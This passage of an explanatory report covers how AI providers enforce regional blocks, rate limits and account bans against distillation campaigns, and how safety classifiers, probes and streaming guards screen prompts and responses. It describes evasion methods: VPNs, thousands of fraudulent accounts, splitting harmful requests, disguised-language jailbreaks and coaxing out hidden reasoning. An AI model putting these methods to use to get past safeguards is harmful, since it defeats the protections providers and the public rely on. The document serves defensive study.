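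In two cases OpenAI investigated, users got around regional blocks with VPNs. In the first, people very likely working from Russia used ChatGPT to write comments for Substack, Telegram, X and other sites. They asked the model to hide linguistic clues that they were Russian, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. In the second, reported in OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), accounts that probably originated in China produced comments and cartoons attacking American technology policy. The account owners wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese.

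In both cases the users got past the block, and OpenAI closed their accounts only after they had used the service. The language of a prompt can help indicate where a user is, but it is an unreliable basis for blocking, since many Russian speakers live in Germany, Israel or Kazakhstan. The block works best against people who make no effort to avoid it, such as a Russian student who wants help with an essay.

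Nationality is harder to establish than location. A network address may show that a computer is in Texas, but it does not show the user's citizenship. Only a document can establish that, and most account holders have never supplied one. Checking is harder still on a business account, because staff of several nationalities may use one API key and the provider cannot tell which of them sent a given request. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time during the June 2026 suspension of its models.

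### How a rate limit works

A provider can count requests more reliably than it can guess ages or locate people. One widely used method for limiting requests is the token bucket, where a "token" is a permit to send one request, not a fragment of text that a model produces.

Each account has a bucket that holds up to a fixed number of tokens and refills at a steady rate. Each request uses one token, and if the bucket is empty, the server refuses the request. The server needs to store only two numbers for each account, the number of tokens left after the last request and the time of that request. When a new request arrives, the server adds the tokens that have accumulated since then, up to the bucket's capacity, and checks whether there is at least one.

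Suppose a bucket holds 20 tokens and refills at 10 a minute.

| Time | Tokens available | Requests sent | Accepted | Refused | Tokens left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9:00:00 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 9:00:30 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 9:01:30 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| 9:05:00 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 19 |

By 9:05 the account would have accumulated 39 tokens, but the bucket holds only 20, so the rest are lost. The user can send a short burst of requests but can't save up for a huge one. If the bucket holds *B* tokens and refills at a rate of *r*, the server accepts at most *B* + *rt* requests in any period of length *t*. Here, at 10 tokens a minute, that is 20 + 10 × 60, or 620 requests in an hour.

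This limit protects the service from overload and restricts what a thief can do with a stolen key before the owner notices. It also slows down anyone who keeps rewording a forbidden request to get it through. But it delays honest users too. A company that wants to summarise 5,000 documents, one request each, would need more than eight hours. Providers usually address this by selling higher limits to established customers.

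The calculation assumes that each person has one account. With *N* accounts the ceiling becomes *N* × (*B* + *rt*), so someone with 24,000 accounts could send 14.88 million requests in the first hour without exceeding any account's limit.

### Copying a model through many accounts

The figure of 24,000 comes from a real case. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models, but their terms forbid outsiders from doing it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. That is an average of about 667 exchanges per account, which the limit in the example would allow in 65 minutes.

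The three campaigns differed greatly in size. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and focused on coding and tool use, according to the law and policy site Just Security. DeepSeek targeted reasoning and also used Claude to score answers for training its own models. Google reported a much smaller campaign against Gemini in the same month, with over 100,000 prompts aimed at copying its reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, which took place between 22 April and 5 June, according to Uren (2026) in a Lawfare newsletter.

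OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* shows even more clearly why a limit on each account isn't enough. It describes a campaign last summer whose operators wanted the model's protected reasoning. This is the internal record the model makes while working through a task, and it can contain information that the final answer leaves out. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing this reasoning in a form they could read, rather than breaking into a database.

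The distillation attack began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. Prompts at the peak averaged four per user over two days, which is too few to be caught by any rate limit that ordinary people would tolerate.

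A provider therefore has to recognise that many accounts belong together. OpenAI found prompts with a common pattern. Anthropic saw that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use, and it also looked at network addresses, shared payment methods and the timing of requests. Computer Weekly reports that Anthropic used details attached to the requests to trace some accounts to specific researchers. Once a provider has linked the accounts, it can apply one shared usage limit to them or close them all.

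Each of these clues can also link unrelated users. Thousands of students may share one university network address, and a whole class may paste in the same exercise on the same evening. A shared payment card is stronger evidence, but it may belong to a family or a small business. Clues are more convincing in combination. Four hundred accounts that share a card, take turns sending requests and work through the same list of questions are unlikely to belong to one family.

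The operators adapt to this kind of detection. According to Just Security, one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its extraction requests with unrelated traffic to hide the pattern, and when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. In September the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA issued a joint warning about such campaigns. It describes operators who spread their requests over several cloud services and resellers and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Resellers are a particular problem for the provider, which may see thousands of small customers as one large one.

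The same agencies found operators testing whether a provider had altered the model's behaviour to hinder them. Giving suspected copiers worse answers has an advantage over a ban, since a banned operator knows at once to open new accounts. But an honest customer mistaken for a copier would also get worse answers and might never learn why.

OpenAI responded to the July campaign by banning the accounts, tightening its sign-up controls, expanding its network monitoring and fixing the bug that had exposed the reasoning. The bug fix was probably the most valuable measure, because it works no matter how many accounts an operator has. Tighter sign-up controls make each new account more expensive, but buyers can get around them. Security firms told Johnson that Chinese companies obtain accounts by the thousand on black and grey markets.

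The evidence about who ran these campaigns is weaker than the evidence that they took place. OpenAI says that people working on behalf of Moonshot AI were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, but it published no technical evidence for this and is unsure whether all the activity was connected. China rejects the US agencies' accusations. Critics point out that the AI developers complaining of theft have themselves faced accusations of taking other people's work as training data. A provider can still close the accounts, because it needs to show only that their users broke its terms.

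### Closing accounts and hearing appeals

Investigators combine technical clues with evidence from users' requests and from outside the service. The users described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* asked ChatGPT to polish their own work reports, which set out the aim of building credible, long-lasting social media accounts and discussed how platforms detect fake ones. They also requested code to automate logins. In the Russian case, OpenAI also examined the website that the comments were promoting. The site was presented as an expert institute with an address in Israel, but OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked had been copied from elsewhere online.

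A provider can do that much work for a few dozen accounts, but for 15,000 it has to depend on automatic matching, where small error rates matter. If a rule wrongly matched one honest account in 10,000 and the provider ran it over 100 million accounts, it would close the accounts of 10,000 innocent people, two-thirds of the number of suspicious users OpenAI counted in July. Requiring a second, independent clue before closing an account would spare most of them, but would leave some of the real operators active for longer.

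After disabling an account, OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). These measures are necessary against someone who would otherwise return within the hour. But if the first decision was wrong, the user loses every account and may appear to be evading a ban when they try to sign up again.

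Both OpenAI and Anthropic let people appeal the closure of their account. In the European Union, data-protection law gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly significant effects on them. A freelancer who lost a year of client work with the account has a better case for review than someone who used it for recipes.

A wrongful account closure can be much harder to appeal than a mistaken age estimate. An adult wrongly placed in teen mode can keep using ChatGPT and correct the error with a selfie. Someone whose account was wrongly closed for belonging to a network of fraudulent accounts has no document to prove that they are unconnected to thousands of strangers. They may also not know what evidence counted against them. Providers have a reason to keep this secret, since explanations that help honest users rebut mistakes also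 help the operators of such networks avoid detection.

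## Screening prompts and responses for dangerous content

To distinguish a request for help with an essay from a request for help with a nerve agent, a provider has to examine the text itself, usually with a safety classifier. Checks on a user's age, location and number of requests cannot make this distinction. Whoever installs the classifier must choose what kind to use, which text it checks, and whether it checks answers after they are finished or while the model is still writing them. These choices affect how long users wait and whether they can see text that the application then has to withdraw.

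### Prompt, response or both

The simplest arrangement runs a classifier once, on the prompt only, before the model answers, so the application never has to withdraw any text. The delay depends mainly on where the classifier runs. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) timed a small open classifier on a local processor at 0.008 seconds per prompt, averaged over batches. Calls over the network to Microsoft's Azure content filter averaged between 1.07 and 2.22 seconds.

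A prompt check is weak because it relies on a prediction of how the model will respond. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) points out that a model given a harmful prompt may refuse, answer with a warning about the law, or produce something harmful. Only the harmful answer hurts anyone, but a prompt check blocks the request in all three cases.

Hu and colleagues tested the same filter at different positions. They used 1,250 single-prompt conversations in English about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, with answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. Human annotators labelled both the prompts and the answers. An answer counted as useful if it was harmless, addressed the prompt and was shown to the user.

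| Position of the filter | Useful answers shown | Harmful answers shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| No filter | 94.0% | 3.68% |
| Response only | 85.68% | 2.40% |
| Prompt only | 47.84% | 1.28% |
| Prompt and response, judged separately | 45.84% | 0.96% |

Filtering the prompt instead of the response gave users 14 fewer harmful answers and 473 fewer useful ones. Part of the gap in useful answers comes from the scoring, which counted a refusal from the model as useful if it addressed the user's request but did not count the filter's standard block message as useful. The benchmark also contains far more harmful prompts than ordinary traffic. On 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public dataset, the gap was smaller. Filtering only the response left 92.55% of answers useful and 0.62% harmful, compared with 84.31% and 0.28% for filtering only the prompt.

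A response check works well in chat because the model refuses most harmful requests, so the filter only has to catch the rest. With an agent, the check may run after a tool has acted.

A classifier can also read the prompt and the response together. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, tested the small open classifier Qwen3Guard-Gen with and without the response. When it read only the prompt, it let through 55.7% of jailbreak attempts and wrongly blocked 26.2% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. When it also read the complete response, those figures fell to 30.3% and 17.1%, although it missed slightly more attempts that used one of the four attack methods.

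*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) likewise found that its best classifier owed almost all of its performance to seeing the response. However, all the classifiers trained for the paper learned from complete exchanges, and one trained only on prompts might have done better than they did when given the prompt alone.

### Constitutional Classifiers and the exchange classifier

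Anthropic's system began with separate classifiers for the prompt and the response, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic trained both on data generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic used Claude to generate prompts and answers of both kinds, then translated them and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. If a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can change the constitution and generate new training data.

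The classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%. They also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, but this increase was not statistically significant.

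In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get an AI system to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system withstood their attempts for five days. By the end of the seventh day, four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works across most questions in a field.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified a weakness in the two-classifier design. Attackers could break a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or get the model to answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the prompt. A classifier that read only the prompt or only the response could miss the connection.

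Such attacks also make the model less competent, so the attacker gets worse help. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find an attack that weakens the model less.

Anthropic replaced its separate prompt and response classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt that produced it. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the exchange each time the model has written another batch of tokens. The server stores its earlier processing of the prompt, so it does not have to repeat that work for every batch. The change increased the computation needed for the safeguards by about 50%, because a larger classifier was now reading the responses.

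### Cascades

A cascade reduces the computation needed for screening by running a lightweight check on all traffic and sending only suspicious exchanges to a more intensive one. A false alarm from the first check wastes some computation but does not block the user, so the operator can let that check flag far more traffic than would otherwise be acceptable.

Suppose the expensive check costs one unit per exchange, the cheap check costs a third of a unit, and the cheap check escalates 10% of traffic. The average cost per exchange is

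1/3 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.433 units.

The first check contributes 0.333 to this total, or about 77% of it. The cascade uses 57% less compute than running the second check on everything. Further savings have to come mainly from the first check, because halving the share of escalated traffic would reduce the total by only about 12%.

Those proportions come from the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built. It needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from the two-stage design. Replacing the more compute-intensive classifier with one based on a newer model had by itself reduced computation by a factor of three.

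A cascade can also miss harmful exchanges that the second, more compute-intensive check would have caught, because the first check didn't flag them. If the first check flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the system catches about 93%. Anthropic therefore set the first check's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its red-team data.

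### Linear probes

A linear probe makes the cheap check almost free, because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed. Let *x* be the list of activations for one token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. The total is called a logit, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability of harm:

*p* = sigmoid(*w·x* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

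A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a logit of 4 gives 98% and a logit of −2 gives 12%.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A single token can look dangerous in a harmless sentence, so Anthropic averages the logits over a window of tokens. Suppose the system blocks at a probability of 50% and the window covers four tokens with logits of 4, −2, −2 and −2. The first token alone would give a probability of 98%, but the average of −0.5 gives 38%, so the system does not block. If two of the four tokens had a logit of 4, the average would be 1 and the probability 73%, so it would block. Averaging reduces false alarms but can delay the response to real harm by a few tokens.

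Anthropic trained its probe with a window of 16 tokens. In live use, Anthropic replaces the window with a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, so the server stores only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

Training is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe's scores throughout that paragraph towards 50%. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so it barely penalises a low score on a harmless opening, even if the answer later becomes harmful. It heavily penalises a confident false alarm in a harmless answer. On roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks.

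*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. But Anthropic's probes flagged more harmless scientific requests than its separate classifiers did. The operator also has to train a new probe for each model, because a probe's weights apply only to the activations of the model it was trained on.

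*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's probes for detecting cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini did not work well on long prompts when they were trained on short ones. Averaging a probe's token scores over a whole prompt can hide a short dangerous passage. If 20 tokens have a logit of 4 and the other 9,980 have a logit of −2, the average is −1.99. The improved designs instead use the highest-scoring tokens or the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens.

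Google also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade that made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence.

### The combined system and its test results

Anthropic's final design uses a linear probe to monitor every exchange while the model is writing. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores in an ensemble:

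final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −1, the combined score is 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 77%. Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On red-team exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other.

Since the probe uses almost no computation, the average computation falls by a factor of eight, from 0.433 units to about 0.055. This matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total at about 1% extra computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

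Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to attack each version. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got usable answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. An answer counted as usable if it met at least half as many scoring criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards.

| System | Red-team queries | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 queries | Relative compute | Flag rate |
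|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier ensemble | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The counts are too small to rank the three newer systems. One had a single serious failure in 198,000 queries. The oldest system's failure rate would have produced about four, but that difference could easily be luck. Together, the newer systems had eight failures in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. This is better evidence that screening both sides of the exchange helps, although Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between campaigns and tested the systems on different Claude models.

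The saving in computation is much clearer than the improvement in refusals, which depends on which earlier system is used for comparison. Anthropic compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% it published in 2025 and calculates a fall of 87%. But its later version of the two-classifier system flagged 0.073% of live traffic, and both intermediate systems flagged less than the final one.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real queries and recorded which ones it would have blocked, without blocking any. Anthropic calls the figure a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. They do not report how many of the flagged queries were harmful.

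If nearly all the traffic was harmless, the false positive rate cannot have been much above 0.05%, and was lower if some of the flags were correct. The figure does not measure the miss rate, since a system that never flagged anything would score 0%. It is also an average over all users. If 1% of queries were about biology and every flag fell on one of them, the system would refuse one biology query in 20.

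Bounty results also depend on who takes part. No bounty participant found a single method that got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions in detail. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak for the final system after an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, but they do not say whether those experts made a comparable attempt to break it. They also found that bugs in the software around a classifier could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was.

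### Whole responses and token streams

An exchange classifier can run once on the finished answer or repeatedly while the model is writing. Waiting for the finished answer gives the classifier the most context but delays the user. At 50 tokens a second, a 600-token answer takes 12 seconds to write, and the check adds to that. An application that shows the text as it arrives avoids the wait but has to withdraw any answer that fails the final check.

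A streaming guard checks an answer as the model produces it. *SentGuard* (2026) does this sentence by sentence, and its tests measure how many unsafe answers the guard catches within the first few sentences. The tests also count a safe answer as a false alarm if the guard flags it at any point, which matters because a long answer gives the guard many chances to be wrong. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the guard would interrupt a harmless 30-sentence answer about 3% of the time.

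Guards that judge every token can react sooner, but they are harder to train. *NExT-Guard* (2026) notes that labelling individual tokens is expensive and subjective, because whether a word is harmful often depends on text far from it. Its method instead monitors internal features of a model that already differ between safe and unsafe text, so it needs no token labels or further training.

The operator also has to decide whether the model should wait for the guard. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that supports both options for probes. The model waits for an inline probe before producing the next token, so the probe can stop the request, but a slow probe delays the answer. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model without delaying it, but its warning may arrive after the application has shown the text. For inline probes, the operator can set a time limit and choose whether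 the system then lets the text through unchecked or blocks it. Blocking could make harmless requests fail whenever the probe is overloaded.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured the delay that a probe added to Beam, a large model made by Reflection AI. Their server released each token only after the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users on four graphics processors, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and total output fell by 4.8%. Running the probe on a fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6%, but used a quarter more hardware.

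Users may see harmful text even if each token is held until the probe has scored it, because the probe may flag the harm too late. Alfano and colleagues divided conversations into short pieces and labelled each as harmful or harmless. Of 2,828 conversations with harmful content, the probe flagged 795 only after the first harmful piece and never flagged another 168. An application that displayed text as the probe cleared it would therefore sometimes have to withdraw part of an answer and replace it with something else, such as a refusal or an answer from a less capable model.

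### Recent alternatives to Anthropic's design

Alfano and colleagues' probe has about 350,000 parameters and, unlike a simple linear probe, keeps a running memory of the conversation. They trained it on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation, most of them harmless, and tested it on 6,282 conversations with agents. It detected 93.1% of the harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a classifier. They had set each classifier's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set.

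The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because its training data resembled the test and Kimi K3 had no special training for the task. On 1,750 isolated cybersecurity requests, the difference was much smaller. The probe caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. The probe raised an alert in 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions and Kimi K3 in 0.03%, though Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole instead of monitoring every token.

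The probe would have stopped most of the recorded attacks that got past Beam's other safeguards, reducing the share of successful attempts from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attackers had no feedback from the probe, so the test does not show how well the probe would withstand someone trying to evade it.

Other developers are making probes easier to install. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes an open framework that runs them inside two widely used programs for serving language models, adding much less overhead than a separate guard model would. *PGuard* (2026) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text, and reports tests on more than 30 benchmarks and on real traffic.

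Streaming guards check each sentence before the model has finished generating it. Wang and colleagues give the example of "how to overdose", which a guard might block at the last word even if the answer goes on to discuss prevention. In *FreoStream*, when a fast guard flags a token, a second component predicts how the answer will continue and checks the text with that continuation included. The system stops the answer only if the second component also classifies it as unsafe. The model keeps generating text during the second check, so an application that also keeps displaying the text may still have to withdraw some of it.

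Wang and colleagues tested *FreoStream* with GPT-4o as the protected model and GPT-5 as the judge. The attacks were rewritten prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and the harmless requests came from four collections designed to provoke mistaken refusals. The underlying guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream with 0.6 billion parameters, missed 17.2% of attacks and wrongly blocked 28.4% of harmless requests. *FreoStream* reduced these figures to 12.5% and 7.2%. When the researchers removed the component that predicts the rest of the answer, wrongful blocks rose to 28.7% while missed attacks barely changed. Prediction therefore accounts for nearly all the reduction in wrongful blocks, and the reduction in missed attacks comes from additional training of the fast guard.

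Li and Zhan built OutGuard to predict, from the activations of a model that accepts images and text, whether the model's answer will be harmful. They train a small classifier on each layer, labelling an exchange as unsafe only if the model gave a harmful answer. An exchange in which the model refused or gave a warning counts as safe, even if the prompt was harmful. The classifiers that do best in validation then vote on new cases. The training and test data include image questions, harmful requests from AdvBench and SafeBench, and XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, to which they added generated images. They report far fewer mistaken refusals than existing guards, with similar detection of harmful content.

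Some guards improve their judgement by writing out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but that takes time. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) trained a guard, CoLaGuard, to replace the written reasoning with six internal steps. They started with 127,000 examples that included written explanations, then removed the explanations one step at a time during training.

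Researchers compared CoLaGuard with GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, on five sets of prompts with 239 to 2,853 examples each. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught and has a maximum of 100. Among the 8-billion-parameter versions, CoLaGuard averaged 84.2 and GuardReasoner 84.4. CoLaGuard did slightly better on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but scored 75.3 on ToxicChat, compared with 78.8 for GuardReasoner.

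Across all its tests on prompts and responses, CoLaGuard ran 12.9 times faster and used 22.4 times fewer tokens. It still needs the complete prompt or response, so it shortens the final check but not the wait for the model to finish. It also produces no written reasoning for a human reviewer to examine when a user disputes a block.

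## Checking that an output is well formed and correct

An answer can pass every screen for dangerous content and still be useless or wrong. The hiring assistant might return a shortlist in a format that the company's software cannot read, or report that a nurse's licence is valid when it expired last year. Builders look for such mistakes by checking whether the answer has the required form, which is the easiest of these properties to guarantee, whether source documents support it, and whether it follows fixed rules.

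### Schema checks and constrained decoding

Software that uses a model's output usually needs it in a fixed layout, most often JSON, a text format that gives each value a named field. A schema describes that layout by listing the required fields, the type of each value and sometimes the allowed values. The simplest safeguard is to let the model finish and then check the output against the schema with ordinary code. This check is exact and takes little compute, but it can only reject a bad output, so the application then has to ask the model again. According to a JSON Schema project case study, which features a company selling an alternative, such retries multiply costs, add seconds or minutes of delay, and may never succeed.

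The alternative, constrained decoding, prevents the model from breaking the schema. Before the model chooses each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, then divides each allowed token's probability by the total for all allowed tokens, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the field "licence" may contain only "valid", "expired" or "none", each a single token, and the nurse's licence has expired. The probabilities are invented.

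| Next token | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---:|---:|
| valid | 50% | 62.5% |
| expired (correct) | 20% | 25% |
| none | 10% | 12.5% |
| anything else | 20% | 0% |

The output now always fits the schema and is slightly more likely to be correct, but the chance of a well-formed false answer has risen from 60% to 75%. The application also no longer gets alerts from the schema check, which a fifth of the outputs would have failed without the constraint.

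*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a real case of this with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that turned requests into calendar entries. When the prompt merely asked for JSON, all 200 outputs fitted the schema and 91.5% were correct. When constrained decoding enforced the same schema, all 200 still fitted it but only 48% were correct. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting's length. For example, a request for 30 minutes with Leo produced an entry that a calendar program would have accepted, with the right date, time, person and topic but a duration of 180 minutes.

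Larger models also make valid but wrong calls to tools. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested whether models called the right function with the right arguments. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced valid JSON every time without schema enforcement, and enforcing the schema left their accuracy at about 55%. Mistral called a function in 54% of cases where none applied, and a schema that describes a function call does not specify when to make one.

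Constrained decoding can also slow a model down or speed it up, depending on the software. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared six systems on about 10,000 real schemas. For one set of function-call schemas, an unconstrained model took 15.4 milliseconds per token. Outlines took about 30 milliseconds, plus 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema, while Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds because it could fill in some of the text without running the model. Verma measured slowdowns of 5% to 27% on newer software serving many requests at once.

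The best system in Geng and colleagues' tests supported twice as many schemas as the worst, and some systems accepted a schema but produced output that broke it. Running the ordinary schema check as well is therefore worthwhile, since it takes almost no compute.

### The dispute over format and reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that format rules make models reason worse. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3-8B scored 75% in plain text, 65% when asked for JSON and 49% when the prompt also specified the fields. But enforced JSON sometimes helped in classification tasks, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

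Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. In a puzzle about the last letters of words, every response from GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before working through the problem. Kurt disputed the study's conclusion in *Say What You Mean*, a reply from the structured-output company .txt. Later researchers tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it.

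*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) attributes most of the loss in accuracy to asking a model for a format, rather than to enforcing the format with software. Across six open-weight models, asking lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for enforcement. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. One of the three, GPT-5.4 nano, did much worse when software enforced formats other than JSON.

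*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that enforcement does no harm if everything else stays the same. Its proof generalises the licence example. If the schema allows the correct answer, removing invalid tokens divides that answer's probability by numbers no greater than one, so the probability cannot fall. In tests on eleven open models, with the prompt and expected format held constant, constrained output matched or beat unconstrained output. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from rules that excluded impossible answers, such as requiring exactly four letters when the puzzle had four words.

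Verma found the opposite on GSM8K. Asking for JSON changed accuracy only slightly and improved it for two of three models, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The proof does not rule out this result, because it assumes the model's reasoning is fixed, and a grammar applied to the whole output can change the reasoning too. Nguyen and colleagues saw no harm even when the JSON included the reasoning, but they used different software and schemas. Those differences may matter, since Ray found that one small model's results changed with the software that ran it.

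It is still disputed whether enforcing a format makes small open models less accurate, so a builder who uses one should measure accuracy with and without enforcement. There is less dispute about the remedy, which is to let the model reason in ordinary text and apply the format afterwards. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026), the GSM8K score of a model with 1 billion parameters rose from 15.2% to 39.0% when it wrote a free draft before the constrained answer. A separate formatting call nearly doubles the number of tokens, according to Nguyen and colleagues, but switching to the strict format at the end of a single answer added fewer than 15.

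### Testing claims against source text

Many applications look up documents and give them to the model along with the question, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. The model may still write things the documents do not support. A groundedness check looks for these by splitting the answer into separate claims and testing each against the documents.

Suppose an airline's chatbot writes, "You can cancel until 24 hours before departure for a £30 fee, and the refund takes five days." The check splits this into three claims, about the deadline, the fee and the refund time. If the airline's policy gives the same deadline, a £50 fee and no refund time, the first claim is supported, the second is contradicted and the third is unsupported. A single verdict on the whole sentence would hide these differences. *Wyvern* (2026), a system for writing reports with citations, scores its citations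 claim by claim for this reason.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes HallDetect, a system that checks the claims in an answer against a source. It cuts the source into passages at five different lengths and looks for the best evidence for each claim at each length. The system flags the whole answer if it finds even one contradiction with high confidence. It also records which passage it compared with each claim, so a reader can see what to correct.

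Other detectors score the answer's words or the answer as a whole, without splitting it. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) compared several of them in *Grounding Probes*, using 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people had marked the unsupported passages. One of the detectors, LettuceDetect, is a small model trained to find such passages. Others are linear probes, like those that screen for dangerous content, but they read the activations of a second model, the observer, as it processes the source and the finished answer, so they also work on answers from closed models.

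| Detector | Correct ranking | F1 | Delay per answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LettuceDetect (large) | 86.4% | 79.2 | 81 ms |
| Probe, observer with 3 billion parameters | 87.9% | 73.8 | 60 ms |
| Probe, observer with 14 billion parameters | 89.4% | 76.3 | 198 ms |
| LettuceDetect and the larger probe combined | 92.4% | 82.0 | at least 198 ms |

"Correct ranking" is the chance that the detector gives a random unsupported answer a worse score than a random supported one, so guessing would give 50%. Delays this short fit easily into a chat. Prompting the smaller observer to judge whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave a ranking score of only 66.1%. Its F1 was 23.9, apparently because it almost never output "yes".

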